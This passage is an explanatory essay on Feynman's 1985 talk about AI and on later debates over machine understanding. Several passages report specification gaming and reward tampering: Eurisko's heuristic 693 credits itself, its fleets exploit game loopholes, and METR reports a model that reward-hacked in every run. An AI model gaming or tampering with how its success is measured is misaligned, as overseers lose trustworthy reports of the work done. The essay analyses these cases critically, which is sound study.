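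The post mentions neither Eurisko nor Feynman, but it draws on a collection of about 60 examples, which Victoria Krakovna explains in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that she assembled from several scattered lists. A copy of the collection, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has two entries on Eurisko. One describes the program putting its name on valuable items and cites Johnson. The other describes the fleets and cites "Lenat, 1983", but gives the title and link of Johnson's article. Neither entry cites Feynman.

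The list wrongly gives a "very large number of stationary and defenseless ships" as an example of a winning fleet. The 1981 ships were slow but heavily armored, and most of the 1982 ships were unarmored but very fast. The list also attributes H59 to a "game-playing agent", though the bug probably had nothing to do with the game.

Whether the fleets count as specification gaming depends on whose intentions matter. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and he says it wasn't a problem that Eurisko found loopholes instead of real naval insights. The game's designers hadn't intended those loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough.

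H59 is a clearer case because nobody wanted it. It also fits what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, where a system interferes with how its success is measured. They write that designers often assume a system can't affect its own objective, and that this holds in a sealed-off simulator but not in the real world. Eurisko never acted in the real world, but it still broke the assumption because its heuristics could edit the records that determined their scores. Tampering depends on what the system can write to, and Lenat's protected code was an early attempt to limit that.

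Most people who use Feynman's version are writing about Feynman. Alvy retells the story of the self-crediting heuristic in the Microsiervos post and says it looks surprisingly like the shortcuts, cheats, hallucinations and exploits of current models. The comparison works for cheats and exploits but is weaker for hallucinations, since a model can state something false without gaining any score by it. *Richard Feynman on AI*, the assessment by the chatbot Grok 3, compares heuristic 693 to game-playing programs that exploit glitches and calls Feynman's remarks about machine weaknesses "remarkably prescient". That is too generous for the bug, which had already happened when Feynman described it. His prediction was that other intelligent machines would have similar faults.

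The researchers' list credits Lenat and Johnson for the story, while a blogger and a chatbot credit Feynman. Some research papers may cite Feynman for heuristic 693, but nothing in the list suggests that his talk introduced the story to the field. Lenat's paper and Johnson's article were both published before the talk.

Reward hacking now occurs in much more capable systems. The AI evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that a model it tested "eventually reward-hacked in every run", according to EA Crux Project's *Reward Hacking*, a secondary source. As with heuristic 693, the score rose without the work it was supposed to measure. Heuristic 693 was a single rule that Lenat could read and remove, but a modern model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in that way.

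## The talk in arguments about machine understanding and anthropomorphism

Just before the Eurisko story, Feynman talked about people who want more from a machine than a good answer. He said they ask whether it will feel good while it works, or whether it will understand what it's doing, "or some other abstraction". In the transcript *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence*, he compares this to asking, "will it be able to scratch the lice out of its hair?" when the machine has no hair and no lice.

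Feynman told the audience to be careful when they say what a human does. If they add something they like, such as "the appreciation of the aesthetic", to the actual result of a person's effort, the task gets harder for the computer. He thought people did this because they wanted there to be something no machine could do. He told the questioner that he wasn't accusing them of it.

Feynman's argument seems to be that you have to define what counts as doing a job before you can find out whether a machine can do it. A person may enjoy the job or feel an itch while doing it, but these feelings aren't part of the job, so a machine can succeed without them. His next example was weather forecasting. A program that is right more often than a human forecaster is better at forecasting, whether or not it feels any enjoyment.

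This doesn't show that machines understand anything. If anything, Feynman concedes in the joke that they don't, just as he concedes that they have no lice. His remark about motives doesn't help much either, since people who badly want to find something machines can't do can still be right when they think they've found it. The argument depends on whether understanding belongs on the same list as enjoyment and lice.

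### Understanding that shows in the results

Suppose two students get full marks on twenty problems, one by memorizing the answers and the other by learning the method. Their marks can't distinguish them until a teacher sets a new problem. So asking whether a student understands is partly asking how they will do on problems they haven't seen, and lice have no bearing on that. Feynman knew that new cases were the hard part, and he gave them as the reason stored photographs weren't enough to recognize Jack.

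*Understanding Understanding* (2024) builds a definition on this idea. It draws on pragmatism, a philosophical tradition in which a concept's meaning can come entirely from its observable consequences, and defines understanding by the answers someone gives across a whole range of questions. Nobody can ask every question, so the paper recommends asking a random sample and accepting high confidence rather than certainty. For example, a program that gets 1% of the questions in a subject wrong has only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of answering 300 random ones perfectly, so a perfect score would be good evidence that its error rate is below 1%. The score would be little evidence of how the program handles questions outside the subject, and the few remaining mistakes could still be serious.

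The paper also recommends asking for explanations, because a good one answers many similar questions at once. But an explanation can be correct without describing what the program did, as when Anthropic's model explained its sum by saying it had carried the one.

Feynman could have accepted all this without giving up his main point, because it still means judging the machine by its results, though by many more of them.

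### The clerk in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment is a harder problem for Feynman. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a book of instructions to answer messages in Chinese. Readers outside think a native speaker wrote the replies. Searle argued that the person doesn't understand Chinese, and that running such a program isn't enough for a computer to understand it either.

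The person in Searle's Chinese Room closely resembles Feynman's file clerk. Feynman used the clerk to show how much can be done without understanding, while Searle wanted to show that understanding is still missing even when the work gets done.

If Searle is right that understanding is something more than results, Feynman assumes what is in dispute when he tells people, in the lice passage, not to add understanding to the results. The passage is therefore a poor answer to whether a machine understands, but a better answer to the question Feynman had been asked, which was whether computers can discover new things. If the Chinese room produced a correct proof of a new theorem, Searle could accept the proof and still deny that anything in the room understood it.

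*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) relates Searle's argument to the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can tell that another being has an inner life. We judge other people's understanding by what they say and do, so it seems odd to refuse that evidence from a machine. A defender of Searle could reply that other people also have brains like ours. The paper notes that when Turing proposed his test, he set aside whether machines can think and asked whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Feynman made fun of the harder question that Turing had set aside.

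The linguist Emily Bender's version of Searle's Chinese room is closer to how a language model learns, because it has no book of instructions. As *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) retells it, someone who doesn't know even the Thai alphabet is locked in a library of Thai books with unlimited time. They might learn from the patterns how to give plausible answers, but Bender argues that they could never really understand Thai. People can test this claim if it means that the person will get some questions wrong, but not if it means that no number of right answers would show understanding, which is Searle's position.

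*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey, conducted before ChatGPT, that asked researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Opinion may have moved a good deal since then.

### Who uses the lice passage

The passage would suit arguments about ChatGPT, but hardly anyone seems to use it in them, and no well-known post or paper appears to apply it to language models. None of the forum comments in HN Theater quotes it, and Colin Marshall's Open Culture article leaves it out. The reposted copy of Veisdal's transcript ends before Feynman gets to it.

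Some people do use the talk to argue more broadly that results are what matter. The Hacker News commenter who called birds "not an optimal design" was agreeing with the statement that "what matters is the end result", and the blog post *Can Machines THINK?* applies the same idea to AI.

Other writers use similar examples without mentioning the talk. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand*, an article about Mitchell and Krakauer's paper, points out that ChatGPT can use the word "tickle" in a sentence but can't feel a tickle, and asks whether it understands the word as we do. This is a better question than the one about lice, because the feeling of a tickle may well be part of what the word means to us, while scratching has nothing to do with forecasting the weather.

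Fair Observer's *Feynman's Fork* (2025) uses Feynman to argue for the kind of extra quality he made fun of. The columnist asks the chatbot Claude about Feynman's story of seeing a student throw a plate in a canteen and working out its wobble for fun, which eventually led to his Nobel Prize-winning work. Claude replies that what kept Feynman going was "something closer to care", and that it doesn't think it cares in that way. The columnist's list of what sets people apart includes "aesthetic pleasure", which is almost exactly what Feynman told his audience not to add.

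A chatbot's account of its own feelings is weak evidence, especially when the questions are leading. But the column also contains a claim about results, which Feynman's argument gives no grounds for dismissing. If people have to care about a wobbling plate to notice it or stick with it, then machines that don't care will make fewer discoveries of that kind. The AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a weak test of this claim because people had already identified the problem as important.

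### The skeptical Feynman

The Nautilus essay of January 2026 does not mention the 1985 talk, and its imagined Feynman is much more suspicious of AI. It relies partly on "cargo cult science", Feynman's name for research that copies the form of science without its substance. It also quotes a line from his blackboard: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The essay mainly warns that people will mistake impressive performance for understanding.

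This directly conflicts with the talk in one place. At the product demonstration, the imagined Feynman waits to hear how anyone could tell whether the machine "truly understands anything at all". In 1985, the real Feynman put that question in the same class as the question about lice.

But most of the essay is about whether scientists understand their tools, which is a separate question. A forecaster might use a program that beats all its rivals without knowing why it works. By the standard of the 1985 talk, the program deserves full credit for its forecasts. Feynman could easily have believed this and also seen that the forecaster has a problem, because they don't know which forecasts to distrust.

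Even the cargo cult story is consistent with judging by results. Feynman describes Pacific islanders who built wooden runways and bamboo control towers after the Second World War, hoping to bring back the cargo planes. They copied the procedure carefully, but "the planes don't land". The essay also criticizes the fact that nobody at the demonstration asks what happens when the input is strange or incomplete, and this criticism is a request for more results.

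The blackboard line doesn't settle much about AI. It makes the ability to create something necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. AI companies create language models and still can't explain much of what happens inside them. Nautilus takes the line to mean being able to take a thing apart, rebuild it and know where it would break, and the companies don't meet that standard.

Programmers argued about this on Hacker News in 2018. One imagined that Feynman would be disappointed by how little we understand machine-learning systems. Another objected that the training method isn't mysterious, and a third answered that this was like claiming to understand organisms because you understand molecules.

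### Neural networks and the Tokyo lecture

People who knew Feynman in those years give a better idea of his views than an imagined product launch. Mjolsness was a teaching assistant for Feynman's Caltech course on the physics of computation between 1983 and 1985 and often joined the lunch discussions afterward, but warns that the recollections come from "decades-old fallible memory".

According to this account, Feynman wanted to train a neural network until it could see and use language. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. He called the network "she" and imagined her learning one skill after another, like a baby, while doting scientists gave her the right tasks in the right order. The details were sketchy, and he never found time for the project.

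Gerald Sussman, an AI researcher visiting from MIT, thought the plan was naive and repeated ideas that had already failed around 1960. Sussman worked in symbolic AI, then the mainstream approach, in which programmers write facts and rules for the machine to reason with. Feynman thought Sussman's "problem is he knows too much" about current research to see that progress would come from somewhere else. Mjolsness judges that Feynman was closer to right, given what neural networks later achieved. But Mjolsness was not a neutral witness, as a student of John Hopfield, who was leading the revival of neural networks at Caltech.

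Feynman hoped to raise a machine like a child, and he also told an audience that machines wouldn't think like people. These views are compatible, because a machine could learn in a childlike order and still work very differently inside. Neural networks offered a way around his complaint that nobody could write a procedure for recognizing a face, because they learn from examples.

Mjolsness also guesses what Feynman would think of AI now, though he admits there can be little certainty. In his view, Feynman would be enthusiastic about the systems that see and use language, and not too worried that they work differently from brains. Feynman would be wary of researchers who stop testing once they get a good result or report only their best scores, which he called "too much happy talk". This picture is consistent with both the lice passage and most of the Nautilus essay.

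A lecture Feynman gave in Tokyo on 9 August 1985, seven weeks before the talk, is easier to check because its text is in print as Feynman (2008), *The Computing Machines in the Future*. It is mostly about making computers smaller, more parallel and more energy-efficient. At the start, he set aside the effort to build smarter machines, though he counted it among the most important possible developments. He said he didn't like the name "artificial intelligence" and that "perhaps the unintelligent machines can do even better than the intelligent ones."

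When someone asked about the brain, Feynman gave an early version of the airplane comparison, with the same birds and cheetah. He added a warning that is missing from the September answers. An engineer may build a machine based on a guess about how the brain works, and it may work very well, but "that does not tell us anything about how the brain actually works". So a machine's good results don't show that it does something the way we do.

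Feynman also explained that a chess master recognized patterns and considered only thirty or forty positions, while chess programs searched through millions. Go had too many possibilities to search this way, and he challenged engineers to build a machine that played it well. DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in 2016 by combining search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions. This method was closer to what he had hoped for at Caltech than to the chess programs he described in Tokyo.

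### "Necessary weaknesses"

In the lice passage, Feynman seems to warn against anthropomorphism, which is describing a machine as if it had human motives, feelings or habits, but he did this himself a few minutes later. He described Eurisko's bugs as "crazy ways of avoiding labor", spoke of "some kind of a psychological distortion", and ended by saying that machines were showing the "necessary weaknesses" of intelligence.

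Feynman may have been joking when he called the weaknesses necessary. He was speaking to a lay audience, had just told them about lice and "lousy little gnats", and never explained why the weaknesses were necessary. Marshall treats the line lightly in the Open Culture article, adapting Arthur C. Clarke's remark about technology and magic to suggest that perhaps "any sufficiently smart machine looks a bit stupid". If that is all Feynman meant, the line is still worth quoting, but it wasn't a prediction.

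Some evidence suggests that Feynman meant more. When he introduced the bugs, he mentioned Lenat's talk about the program and promised to give his own comment afterward. He then said that both bugs "show intelligence". The transcript is rough here, but the comment sounds like something he had thought about before that evening, and had perhaps already said to Lenat. He also told the audience, as a general rule, that anyone who wants an intelligent machine will get this kind of behavior.

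A more careful version of that rule would be about scores. If a program keeps whatever raises its score, it will keep any trick it finds that raises the score without doing the work. The program doesn't have to be lazy or want anything. The same kind of search can find a winning fleet or a trick like heuristic 693.

Feynman's word "necessary" is too strong. Two bugs in one program can't show that every intelligent machine will have such bugs. The program also has to be able to reach the trick, which is why Lenat put some of the code out of its reach. Even a very simple program that tries things at random and keeps whatever scores highest will keep a trick it stumbles on, though a cleverer program is likely to find more of them.

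People who apply the line to AI systems that cheat at their tasks are probably justified if they mean this rule about scores. The chatbot-written *Richard Feynman on AI* also treats the remark as foreseeing hallucination and bias. Hallucination is a weak fit, as it was in Alvy's comparison, and bias copied from training data is a different fault, since the model is doing what it was trained to do. *Richard Feynman's View* makes the opposite mistake and treats the weakness as a limit of AI at the time, though Feynman called it necessary while saying that intelligent machines were getting close.

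*Can Machines THINK?* lists "self-deception" among the built-in drawbacks of intelligence, human or artificial. To deceive itself, a machine would need beliefs, and nothing in the story of heuristic 693 shows that Eurisko had any. "Avoiding labor" is easier to defend because it can mean that the score went up and the work didn't get done. Taking the phrase as evidence that the machine was lazy goes beyond the result, which Feynman had asked his audience not to do.
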